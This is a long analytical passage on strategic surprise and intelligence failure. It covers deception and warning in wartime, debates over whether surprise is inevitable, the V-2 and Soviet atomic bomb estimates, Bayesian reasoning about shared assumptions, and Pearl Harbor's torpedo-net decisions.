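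Most successful deceptions strengthened what the victim already believed. Daniel and colleagues explain this partly with psychological research on stress. People hold on to their existing beliefs when they are relaxed and see no decision to make, or when they are under great pressure and have no time to think. They are most open to contrary evidence in between, when a decision matters and they still have time. This makes warning harder, because early evidence tends to reach leaders while they are relaxed, and the clearest evidence arrives in the last hours, when they are under pressure.

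Deception can survive a leak, because a victim who finds the truth may not trust it. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten cases in which valuable secrets, five genuine and five planted, apparently fell into an enemy's hands. The recipients believed all five planted secrets and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases are too few for a general rule, but the pattern fits Stalin's behaviour in 1941.

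An attacker can sometimes achieve surprise just by making the warning signs ordinary. In February 1942, two German warships, the Scharnhorst and the Gneisenau, sailed through the English Channel while British coastal radar was almost useless. The Germans had jammed it a little more strongly each day, and the operators had got used to the interference. In the earlier example, this is like raising the share of quiet days on which the indicator appears. If that share rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, the chance of an attack when the indicator appears falls from 1.8 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

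A good estimate of an attacker's capability limits how far the attacker can mislead the defender about its intentions. In the summer of 1943 the Allies tried to convince Germany that they were about to invade France. German intelligence judged that Britain did not have the resources, and Germany did not reinforce the coast. The British learned from this. By 1944 they had 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing and invented enough others to double the number, so that a second landing at Calais would seem possible. Strong German forces waited near Calais for six weeks after the Normandy landings.

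### Fear of provoking the attacker

Leaders may believe a warning and still hesitate to act on it, because preparations for defence look much like preparations for attack. In June 1941 Stalin would not let his commanders bring the border forces to full readiness because he feared giving Germany a pretext. He also seems to have suspected that the warnings were Allied provocations meant to draw him into the war.

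The fear that mobilising would provoke war was disastrous for the Soviet Union, but it had some basis. In July 1914 Russia ordered a general mobilisation during a crisis over Serbia, and Germany, whose own war plan depended on speed, declared war on 1 August. Waiting can also be reasonable when an attack seems unlikely. If the evidence suggests a 2 per cent chance of attack and mobilising would add 3 percentage points, mobilising raises the risk of war to 5 per cent, although it leaves the country better prepared if war comes. A leader has to weigh that preparation against the added risk, usually without good estimates of the chance of war in either case.

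This difficulty is much smaller for a new weapon. A state can study a rival's torpedo, or develop a decoy against it, without moving troops towards a border. Some defensive programmes alarm rivals, but rarely within days.

### Attackers who have not decided

Intelligence services can't discover a decision that nobody has made. Soviet troops held "exercises" near the Czechoslovak border for most of the summer of 1968, and Moscow decided to invade only at the last minute. Daniel and colleagues point out that the exercises let the Soviet leaders prepare without committing themselves. If the Czechoslovak government had backed down, Moscow could have sent the troops home without losing face. An agent in the Kremlin in July could truthfully have reported that the leaders had not decided whether to invade.

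Until the attacker decides, the same preparations serve whether it attacks or backs down. Grabo found that the early deployments are the easiest to detect, so the defender can see what the attacker does while it may still back down, but often misses what it does after committing to attack. Even if radar or a patrol detects the last moves, three hours' notice gives a government little time to reconsider its policy.

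An attacker can also decide to attack and then change its mind, as Hitler repeatedly did over his offensive in the west. Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence who opposed Hitler, passed the planned dates to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, Gijsbertus Sas. Sas had an excellent source, but each time Hitler postponed the attack after a correct report, the next report became less believable. By the time Sas reported the right date in May 1940, his superiors had largely stopped trusting him.

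### Counting only the attacks that happened

Most of the evidence so far comes from individual cases, and a striking case may not be typical. Ronald Sherwin and Barton Whaley instead compared 93 strategic attacks from 1914 to 1973, recording whether the attacker used deception and whether the victim was surprised. Surprise was much more common when attackers used deception. This agrees with the finding of Daniel and colleagues, whose group included Sherwin, that deception almost always helps those who try it.

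A collection like this leaves out attacks that never took place, which can make deception look more effective than it is. Suppose that attackers plan 100 operations with deception, and the deception works in 60. In the other 40 the victim sees through it and prepares, and the attackers cancel 30 of these. A historian would then find 70 attacks, 60 of which achieved surprise, and calculate a success rate of 86 per cent instead of 60 per cent. Attackers who use deception may also be better organised in other ways, so some of their success may not be due to the deception.

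The omission matters even more for the study of warning, because the 93 attacks show how often victims were surprised when an attack came, but not how often the same troop movements and rumours led to nothing. Leaders need to know this rate of false alarms when deciding whether to believe such signs. Estimating it requires studying crises that ended without an attack as well.

The choice of battles can distort the results too. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations. Earlier writers had estimated more than 80 per cent. Forty is a small sample, and a count of how often commanders use deception does not show how well it works. But the gap suggests that earlier writers relied too much on famous operations, which are often famous because the deception succeeded. People who plan deceptions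 may also be tempted to overstate their effect. Roger Hesketh, who worked on the Normandy deception and wrote its history, compared people in his position to Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust the chariot raised.

### Whether surprise is inevitable

Betts subtitled his 1978 article "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable". He meant that failures will recur whatever governments do, not that every attack must succeed. He argued that the usual remedies either are impractical, because leaders have too little time, or cause new problems while solving old ones. Assuming the worst, for example, would produce more false alarms. Analysts who reported much weaker signs might catch 99 per cent of attacks instead of 90 per cent, but if those signs appeared on 20 per cent of quiet days, there would be about 200 false alarms for each true one. Punishing analysts who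 miss an attack would also push them to report weaker signs.

Other remedies aim to give leaders a wider range of opinion. A government can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues soon discount someone whose job is to disagree. It can also let several agencies argue their cases before the leader, an arrangement called multiple advocacy. Betts objected that this strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones, and that leaders who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree.

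There is also no simple rule about which evidence to trust. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials went wrong partly because they preferred the latest raw reports to careful analysis. In October 1973, officials made the opposite mistake and set aside raw indicators that contradicted the finished analysis. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, likewise argues that Israel was surprised in 1973 because its intelligence officers fitted ample evidence to a preconception.

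The reforms proposed in Israel after that war give Betts's pessimism some support. They included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central body to evaluate evidence. Betts noted that the United States already had an equivalent of each, or had until shortly before. American intelligence still failed to foresee the war. This shows that good organisation was not enough, though it does not prove the reforms were useless, because the American agencies were watching from much further away and had less at stake.

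Betts kept to this view. The CIA's review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, a later book of his, describes him as particularly critical of people who think better analytic procedures can prevent intelligence failures. In 2005 an official commission on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons proposed more centres to bring together analysts from different agencies. Betts replied that such centres would reduce competition between analysts and become large bureaucracies that kept information to themselves. Handel was, if anything, more pessimistic. He thought decades of research on surprise had mostly explained why it is almost always unavoidable and had done very little to help prevent it.

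Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, disagrees with much of this. He studied successful warnings as well as failures, and concluded that general warnings are easy to obtain but rarely move leaders to act. Leaders act when they have precise intelligence about a particular attack and are willing to listen. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers worked out the target and approximate date of the Japanese attack. Admiral Nimitz trusted them and placed his aircraft carriers accordingly, and the Americans sank four Japanese carriers. If Dahl is right, collecting more intelligence matters much more than Betts allowed, provided the intelligence is specific.

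Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, also political scientists, agree with Betts that psychology is central but are more hopeful. They blame particular people in key positions whose motives led them to suppress doubt, rather than limits that all leaders share. They compare failures with later successes by the same governments. Stalin's government, for example, misread the evidence in June 1941 but made good use of intelligence in the battle for Moscow that autumn and winter. If individuals cause the failures, governments can appoint more open-minded people, and leaders can learn from a disaster.

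At both Midway and Moscow the war had already begun, so nobody had to decide whether the enemy was hostile, which weakens these successes as a reply to Betts. In the earlier example, attacks came on only 1 day in 1,000, so the indicator meant a 1.8 per cent chance of attack. If the chance of attack is already 1 in 10, the same indicator raises it to about 67 per cent. In wartime, leaders can therefore respond correctly to evidence that would have been a weak reason to act in peacetime, without having become wiser or more open-minded. Bar-Joseph and McDermott's cases show that leaders can improve within a war, but the cases are less useful as evidence about the first attack, which is the hardest to foresee.

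Davis takes a middle position. He accepts that tactical warning will sometimes fail, and wants strategic warning to reduce the damage when it does. He would make strategic warning a responsibility of the whole government rather than of the intelligence services alone, since the officials who control budgets and forces are the ones who can prepare. His approach partly avoids the dispute over whether surprise is inevitable, because a country that has hardened its airfields and stored spare parts will suffer less from a surprise attack even if its leaders dismiss every report. Kott similarly advised investing in the means to recover from unexpected weapons.

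### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

The American warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine are the best recent evidence that a government can foresee the opening attack of a war. Most of the usual obstacles to warning were present. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them, which looked like a false alarm. When the build-up resumed in the autumn, Russia again described its troop movements as exercises and denied planning to invade.

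American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded that President Putin was preparing a large invasion. In early November 2021, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to tell Russian leaders that the United States knew of the preparations. Over the following months, the US government published unusually detailed intelligence, including reports that Russia planned to stage a pretext for war. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion began, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack.

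The publicity might have produced a self-defeating warning. If Putin had called off the invasion, many people would have concluded that Washington had invented the threat, and American officials would have struggled to prove otherwise. Press reports had given 16 February as a date for the invasion, and some commentators were already mocking the warnings after that day passed without an attack.

Ikani argues that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and this one succeeded only in part. The American judgment was correct and early, and it gave allied governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons. But it did not deter Russia, and several European governments did not believe it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the danger, partly because he feared panic and damage to the economy, and he ordered a general mobilisation only after the invasion had begun. Ukrainian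 forces did move many of their aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes, which saved much of the equipment. Betts's gap between warning and response remained, even though this warning was far more precise than most.

The Americans and the French also made opposite mistakes about this war. American officials judged Russia's intention correctly but overestimated its army, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days. French intelligence correctly thought that conquering Ukraine would take an enormous toll on Russia, but wrongly inferred that Putin would choose another course.

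## Checking a rival's capability against physics and industry

There is a good argument that a rival's capability should be easier to estimate than its intention. Weapons take years to design, test and manufacture, which gives a defender many chances to notice them. The work needs factories, raw materials and test ranges, and these leave traces that a spy or a camera can find. The laws of physics are the same in both countries, so the defender's own scientists can work out what the rival could build. A defender can check an estimate against this evidence and correct it before the rival uses the weapon. Capability is not always easier to estimate, however. In 2022, American officials read Putin's intention correctly but misjudged the Russian army.

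Analysts can apply few of these checks to a decision to attack, because leaders can make it in an afternoon and physics can't rule it out. If this argument is right, a careful defender should usually be able to avoid technological surprise, even if Betts is right that surprise attacks will keep succeeding.

Two cases from the 1940s are good tests of the argument because the conditions favoured the defender. Britain in 1943 and the United States in 1948 both had first-rate scientists, time to investigate and solid evidence of what the rival was doing, but both got important things wrong.

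### The German rocket of 1943

The V-2 rocket took years to develop. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war, the German army began work on large rockets in about 1930 and planned the V-2 in 1936. It first flew successfully in October 1942, and the first V-2 fell on London in September 1944.

Britain had its first hint in November 1939, when an anonymous writer sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a report on German weapons research. The report mentioned rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. It covered so many projects that some officials thought the Germans had planted it, and British intelligence learned almost nothing more about the rocket for three years. The rocket's long development gave Britain less warning than it should have, because nobody was looking for most of that time. When an agent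 reported trials in December 1942, about 21 months remained before the first rocket attacks.

By the summer of 1943 the rocket project had left plenty of traces, and as Bonen would have expected, its scale made it hard to hide. Agents and prisoners of war had described the rocket, and in June, photographs of Peenemünde showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet across. *Miracle Weapons* (1943), a report dated 26 June from Air Scientific Intelligence, the small Air Ministry section that the physicist R. V. Jones ran, concluded that the rocket certainly existed.

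Nobody in London knew what fuel the rocket used. British rocket engineers worked with cordite, a solid propellant, and most of the experts assumed that the Germans did too. A cylinder the size of the objects, 38 feet long and 7 feet across, would hold about 41 cubic metres of cordite, weighing about 66 tonnes. The experts estimated that the rocket weighed 60 to 100 tons, with two to eight tons of explosive in the warhead.

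Cordite also made it hard to see how the rocket could fly far enough. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the speed a rocket gains is:

exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel is gone)

Solid fuel burns inside the container that stores it, so the whole container must be heavy enough to withstand the pressure. Suppose the container weighs 80 per cent as much as the fuel. With 10 tons of fuel and no warhead, the rocket weighs 18 tons at launch and 8 tons once the fuel is burned, and it gains 0.81 times its exhaust speed. A bigger rocket gains no more speed, because the container's weight grows in proportion to the fuel's.

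The real V-2 weighed about 13 tons at launch and burned about 9 tons of alcohol and liquid oxygen, so it gained 1.18 times its exhaust speed. Thin tanks held the propellants, and pumps forced them into a small combustion chamber, the only part that had to withstand the full pressure. Range increases roughly with the square of speed, so with a similar exhaust speed the solid-fuel rocket would travel less than half as far. An engineer who assumed cordite therefore had to imagine a second stage, or a giant mortar to launch the rocket.

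Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe in the German rocket. At a meeting of the Defence Committee on 29 June 1943, he argued that the Germans would not spend time and effort on anything so unwieldy. Because the objects at Peenemünde lay in the open without camouflage, he suspected a hoax to distract Britain from a real project, possibly a flying bomb. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, he reasoned that the rocket would need huge thrust and therefore a huge charge of solid fuel, which would require a huge body and, in turn, a conspicuous launcher, which nobody had found.

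Cherwell's reasoning is sound if the rocket uses solid fuel. He was also right that a 60-ton rocket would make a poor weapon, and to suspect a flying bomb, which the Germans were also testing at Peenemünde. But he doubted only that the rocket existed, when the absurdity of a 60-ton rocket was an equally good reason to doubt the weight.

*Scientific Intelligence* (Jones, 1947), a postwar lecture, describes how Jones answered the theory that the German rocket was a hoax without trying to prove that the rocket was feasible. Jones reasoned that a successful hoax would probably lead Britain to bomb Peenemünde, so the Germans would attempt one only if the place did not matter to them. He had a circular about petrol coupons in which a minor clerk in the German Air Ministry listed the air force's experimental stations, apparently in order of importance. Peenemünde came above several that Britain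 knew to be important. The clerk could hardly have expected the circular to reach London, so it was better evidence than anything the Germans had left on view.

Duncan Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the inquiry, also thought that nobody would stage a hoax likely to draw bombers to a valuable station. The committee agreed to attack Peenemünde, and nearly 600 bombers did so on the night of 17 August.

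The circular proved that Peenemünde was genuine but contained nothing about the rocket's fuel or weight. Jones's section knew no more about either than anyone else, and its report of 26 June estimated the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons. In the lecture, Jones contrasts the experts' figure of 80 tons with his own nearly correct figure of 12, but he reached that figure only later, with more evidence.

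Most of the experts changed their minds about the design after Isaac Lubbock, a fuel specialist at an oil company, visited the United States in late summer 1943. There he learned how to pump liquid fuel into a rocket's combustion chamber. Within days of returning, he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket the size of the one in the photographs. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. They could have considered liquid fuel earlier, since the American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and published a paper on the subject in 1936.

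Cherwell still predicted in October that the rocket would turn out to be "a mare's nest". The mistaken idea about fuel that led him to dismiss it also led those who believed in it to fear a warhead about ten times too heavy. In November a group of scientists reported that a rocket of 60 to 70 tons with a ten-ton warhead was possible, and intelligence officers wasted much effort looking for giant mortars. Earlier that year officials had calculated that one ten-ton warhead landing on London every hour could in theory kill 108,000 people in a month. The real warhead weighed just under a ton, and V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain in a little over six months.

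Jones concluded that a scientific expert is a source of intelligence, someone who "spies on the laws of nature", and can be wrong like any other source. He had first learned this in June 1940, when he worked out that German bombers would navigate by radio beams. A leading authority on radio waves advised that such a beam could not bend far enough round the earth to reach an aircraft over England. Churchill ordered a search flight anyway, and its crew found the beams where Jones expected them. Jones had a motive for telling these stories, because he was arguing for an independent scientific intelligence service with the final word over the experts, but the documents of 1943 support his account of the rocket.

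Scientists in different countries can draw different conclusions from the same laws of physics. British experts assumed that the Germans would solve the problem of propulsion the way the British would have. This was mirror-imaging, a criticism usually made of people who misread a rival's motives, applied here to engineering. German scientists also misjudged physics when they decided that an atomic bomb was not practicable, and they did little about it while the Americans were building one.

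### The Soviet atomic bomb

The CIA also underestimated a rival's technology in the late 1940s. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to President Truman dated 6 July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second.

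Langan Riekhof and Lin give a larger error, writing that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. They cite this memorandum, which does not support the claim, but other forecasts were off by that much. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarizes a book, lists several. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told Congress it would take twenty years. The Air Force's forecast was about right. Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

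The CIA's error was still serious. In July 1948 its analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably need five more years to test an atomic bomb, but it needed only about 14 months. The analysts were also overconfident, since even the date they called "remotely possible" was too late. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found widespread overconfidence in more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials, although two minutes of training reduced it.

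*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the agency's estimates from 1946 to the first Soviet atomic test. As analysis continued, the estimates became more precise but less accurate.

| Date of the estimate | When the analysts expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest, on worst-case assumptions |
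| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949, five days before the test | The same as in July 1948 |

The worst-case estimate of June 1947 was only about four months too late, and it came from a simple comparison with the American project. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small reactor running, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and would now progress as fast as the Americans had. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950. The Soviet Union had actually started its first reactor in December 1946, and its first test followed 32 months later, in August 1949.

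Steury thinks American experience was not a valid guide to how long the Soviet Union would need. Soviet scientists had advantages the Americans had lacked, including spies, published American reports, captured German specialists and the certainty that a bomb would work. But the Soviet Union ended up matching the American pace almost exactly. The analysts' mistake was to treat that pace as the worst case and expect the Soviet Union to take longer.

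Western analysts expected slower Soviet nuclear progress mainly because of uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys had shown no rich deposits in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain controlled most of the rich ore elsewhere, and they restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. Soviet ore was poor, often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, whereas the best ore in Western hands was at least 50 per cent. But the Soviet Union could use it, and by 1946 was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

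A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, provided good evidence against the assumption. In January 1947 he reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use pure calcium to extract uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had any other use for so much of it. That summer, shipping papers showed three rail wagons of it leaving for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German scientist Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium. Wartime aerial photographs confirmed his account of the plant's output.

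The analysts calculated that that much calcium could be used to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they trusted the geological surveys over the calcium shipments, and wrote in their June 1947 report that the Soviet Union appeared to be building two large reactors to make plutonium, but that its ore could not support a project of that size.

Even the analysts' own ore figures allowed for an early bomb. They estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 435 tons of uranium. The first Soviet plutonium reactor, which started in June 1948, held about 150 tons. Once a country has enough uranium for one reactor, a shortage of ore limits how many bombs it can make much more than it delays the first. The analysts partly recognised this in the memorandum of July 1948. After learning that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought,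 they concluded that the Soviet Union could make more bombs by 1955, but they did not predict an earlier first bomb.

Steury reports that Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who had worked on the calcium, blamed the failure on hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them physicists and engineers, were used to hard data and distrusted reports from spies. They may also have paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to it. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, likewise thinks the office was too preoccupied with Soviet intentions.

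According to Jackson's summary of his book in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton blames organisation for the American failure to foresee the Soviet bomb. American nuclear intelligence did well against Germany, when Groves controlled all of it, and badly against the Soviet Union, when nobody had that control. Organisation may have contributed, but Germany was also an easier target because it never came close to a bomb and Allied troops soon captured its scientists. British intelligence also based its estimate on the shortage of ore. It expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951, which was closer than the American estimate but still more than a year late.

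Physical evidence eventually corrected the estimate. Within days of the test, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific. Chemists identified it as the product of a bomb, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. The argument from physics was right in that a government cannot easily hide a nuclear explosion, but the evidence came too late to serve as a warning.

The CIA made a similar mistake about China in August 1964. According to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*, photographs showed that a site at Lop Nor was certainly for nuclear tests and would be ready in about two months. But the agency assumed that China's bomb would use plutonium from a small reactor at Baotou, which could not produce enough until mid-1965. China tested a bomb made with enriched uranium instead on 16 October 1964.

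### When the evidence rests on one assumption

An estimate of capability should improve as traces accumulate, because a weapons programme lasts for years and analysts can keep going back to it. Suppose that analysts start with a 20 per cent chance that a rival is close to building a weapon. They then find four independent traces, each three times as likely if the programme is near success as if it is not. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and each trace multiplies the odds by 3:

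(1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 20.25

Odds of about 20 to 1 correspond to a probability of 95 per cent. An analyst watching for an attack that comes on 1 day in 1,000 would need nine such traces to be as sure, and might have only a few days to find them.

The result is very different if all four traces depend on the same assumption. Suppose they are a new power line, extra guards, newly hired chemists and large deliveries, all at one factory that the analysts believe makes material for the weapon. If the analysts are right, each trace has a 90 per cent chance of appearing when the programme is near success and a 30 per cent chance when it is not. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the factory only makes fertiliser for a growing market, in which case each trace has a 90 per cent chance of appearing whether or not the programme is near success.

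Among 1,000 hypothetical rivals like this one, 200 are near success, and about 131 of those show all four traces. The analysts are right about the factory in 640 of the other 800 cases, and only about 5 of these show all four. In the remaining 160 cases the factory makes fertiliser, and about 105 show all four. So of the 241 rivals with all four traces, 131 are near success, which is 54 per cent rather than 95.

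More traces from the same factory would hardly help, because a busy fertiliser factory would produce them all too. However many the analysts found, the probability could not rise above 56 per cent. They would learn more by testing the assumption, for example by getting a sample of what the factory makes. The CIA did this in 1947, when it analysed calcium from Bitterfeld and found it suitable for uranium production. The agency did not test the geological surveys as thoroughly.

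In the Soviet case, the shared assumption lowered the estimate instead of raising it. The calcium shipments and the reports of German scientists at work were largely separate evidence, but the analysts discounted both because they assumed the Soviet Union lacked good ore. Cherwell's mistaken idea about fuel similarly led him to dismiss the evidence from prisoners, agents and photographs.

### How often estimates are wrong, and in which direction

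The V-2 and the Soviet bomb are well known partly because the estimates failed, so they cannot show how often such estimates fail. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, two American political scientists, studied US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and published their results in 2014. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch reports nine overestimates out of 16 in *Weapons grade*, an account of Montgomery's work in 2010.

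Montgomery blamed these errors mainly on existing policy, which he thought had often distorted the analysts' conclusions. Among his examples were American warnings that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, which grew more serious in the early 2000s, just as Washington became more hostile to it. In 2010 he considered the warnings dubious. That November North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. A count of overestimates can therefore change when new evidence appears, although the plant does not prove that the earlier warnings were accurate.

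Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Writing in 2018 for Good Authority, he reported that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes had been right well over 90 per cent of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. He also found that estimates were worse for large and complex programmes, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for this. That counts against the idea that a bigger programme is easier to judge because it leaves more traces. International inspections tended to improve estimates.

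The difference in accuracy may arise because Montgomery and Mount judged each country's programme as a whole, whereas Bollfrass counted individual estimates. If an agency reports every year on 50 countries, and 45 of them have no programme, it can be right 90 per cent of the time while misjudging every real programme. The Foreign Office official who denied every year that war was coming was usually right for the same reason. The disagreement over the direction of the errors is harder to resolve. It may come partly from coverage, since Bollfrass counts the failure to foresee Soviet missiles in Cuba as an underestimate, and a study of national bomb programmes would leave that out.

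Estimates are also hard to score. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* gives the example of a forecast of 500 missiles when the true number is 510. Most people would call that correct, but it is unclear how large the gap must be before the forecast counts as wrong.

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist and the husband of Roberta Wohlstetter, compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts came from the annual reports that Secretaries of Defense had made to Congress since the early 1960s. In about four-fifths of cases, the true number was higher than even the top of the forecast range. Many people at the time believed instead that the Pentagon habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race.

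Critics objected to Wohlstetter's choice of period and weapons. His series began just after the overestimates of the missile gap, and it left out anti-missile defences, where American officials had also expected more than the Soviet Union built. The 51 forecasts were not independent either. A Secretary of Defense who wrongly expected the Soviet Union to stop at a certain number of missiles would repeat the mistake in several annual reports, so Wohlstetter had found a few long-lasting errors rather than dozens of separate ones. His figures refute the claim that the Pentagon always overestimated Soviet forces, but they do not show that it usually underestimated them.

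The overestimates of the 1950s and the underestimates of the 1960s were largely mistakes about Soviet decisions. In the late 1950s American analysts worked out how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union could produce and assumed it would produce that many. Its leaders deployed only a handful of the first model and waited for better ones. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions. They estimated these missiles more accurately, although they did poorly on shorter-range ones. In the 1960s American officials expected Moscow to accept a smaller force than their own, but it kept building.

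A forecast of how many missiles a rival will have in five years therefore depends on intention as well as capability. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American analysts put virtually all of their effort into Soviet capabilities and mostly relied on assumptions about Soviet strategy. The mistakes about the V-2 and the first Soviet atomic bomb were more technical. British experts knew that Germany wanted a weapon to use against London, and the CIA knew that Stalin wanted a bomb, but both misjudged how the rival would make it.

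Long-term intentions can also be easier to judge than the argument for focusing on capability implies. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) covers nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, apparently because analysts learned from their early failures.

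The time analysts have to answer a question may therefore matter more than whether it concerns capability or intention. A government that decides to develop a bomb usually has to pursue it for years, so analysts have time to notice the decision and correct their mistakes. They have much less time when a rival with troops already in place is deciding whether to attack, or when one that already has the material for a bomb is deciding whether to finish it.

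## Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war: both surprises at once

Most of the technological surprises described so far had different victims from the surprise attacks, or happened in different years. Any contrast between them might therefore come from the victim or the period rather than the kind of surprise. Two attacks largely avoid this problem. In December 1941 the United States misjudged both Japan's plans and its torpedoes, and in October 1973 Israel misjudged both Egypt's plans and its missiles.

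### Japan's plans in 1941

By late November 1941 American leaders expected war with Japan. On 27 November Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, sent a message to Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". Stark expected Japan to move within days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii.

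A naval court that investigated the disaster in 1944 found that Kimmel and his advisers knew Japan could bomb Hawaii and might do so without declaring war (Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, *Report of Navy Court of Inquiry*, 1946). They thought Japan would not attack, because striking American territory would unite a divided public behind a war. The attack did unite the public, but that prospect had not deterred Japan's leaders.

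American officials had also imagined the attack fairly accurately. In January 1941 Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote that a war might begin with a surprise raid on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. He ranked bombing as the most likely danger and torpedo planes second. The Naval Base Defense Air Force's *Naval Air Station Letter 31 March 1941* (1941), written by air commanders in Hawaii, considered a sudden raid and noted that Japan had never declared war before attacking. The American ambassador in Tokyo reported a rumour that Japan was planning such a raid. The Navy Department passed the rumour on to Kimmel, adding that it "places no credence in these rumors".

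Some of the best evidence never reached Hawaii. According to the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), American codebreakers had read orders telling Japanese agents to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Nobody told Kimmel or General Walter Short, the Army commander there. Kimmel learned on 2 December that US intelligence had lost track of several Japanese aircraft carriers, but did not tell Short.

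Without a date, Kimmel could not have kept a full watch for those carriers. A carrier force might be 700 miles away at dusk and launch its planes at dawn. A circle of that radius is about 4,400 miles in circumference, and a patrol plane could see about 25 miles to either side, so a full search needed about 88 planes every day. Crews could not fly daily, and the naval court put the total requirement at 180 to 270 planes. Hawaii had 69 Navy patrol planes and six suitable Army bombers. The Department of Defense review accepts the shortage but points out that Kimmel could have used cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. On the morning of the attack, Army radar operators reported the incoming planes when they were 132 miles away, but the officer who took the call had almost no training for the job and assumed they were American bombers due from California.

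### A harbour too shallow for torpedoes

Anti-torpedo nets can protect a fleet at anchor. The US Navy had good reason to consider them after British planes torpedoed Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto in November 1940. Stark wrote that month that his concern for the fleet, "already great, has become even greater".

Stark nevertheless played down the need for nets three months later in a letter to Kimmel, the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941). A torpedo dropped from a plane dives before it rises to its running depth, and Stark wrote that it needed at least 75 feet of water, preferably 150. Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep. Taranto seemed to fit the rule, since the British had reportedly dropped their torpedoes in 84 to 90 feet. Nets were also heavy and would obstruct a crowded harbour. According to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the admiral in charge of the base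 advised against them in March, partly because of the depth, and Kimmel agreed to do without them until a lighter net was developed.

In June the Navy withdrew the 75-foot rule. Admiral Royal Ingersoll wrote, in the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), that some American and British torpedoes now made much shallower dives, so nobody could assume that an anchored ship was safe. He added that several of the Taranto torpedoes might have entered water only 66 to 72 feet deep. But he called an attack in 60 feet or more "much more likely" than one in shallower water. Kimmel received a copy and could have read it as a warning, or as reassurance because Pearl Harbor was only 45 feet deep. The Navy did not install torpedo nets there.

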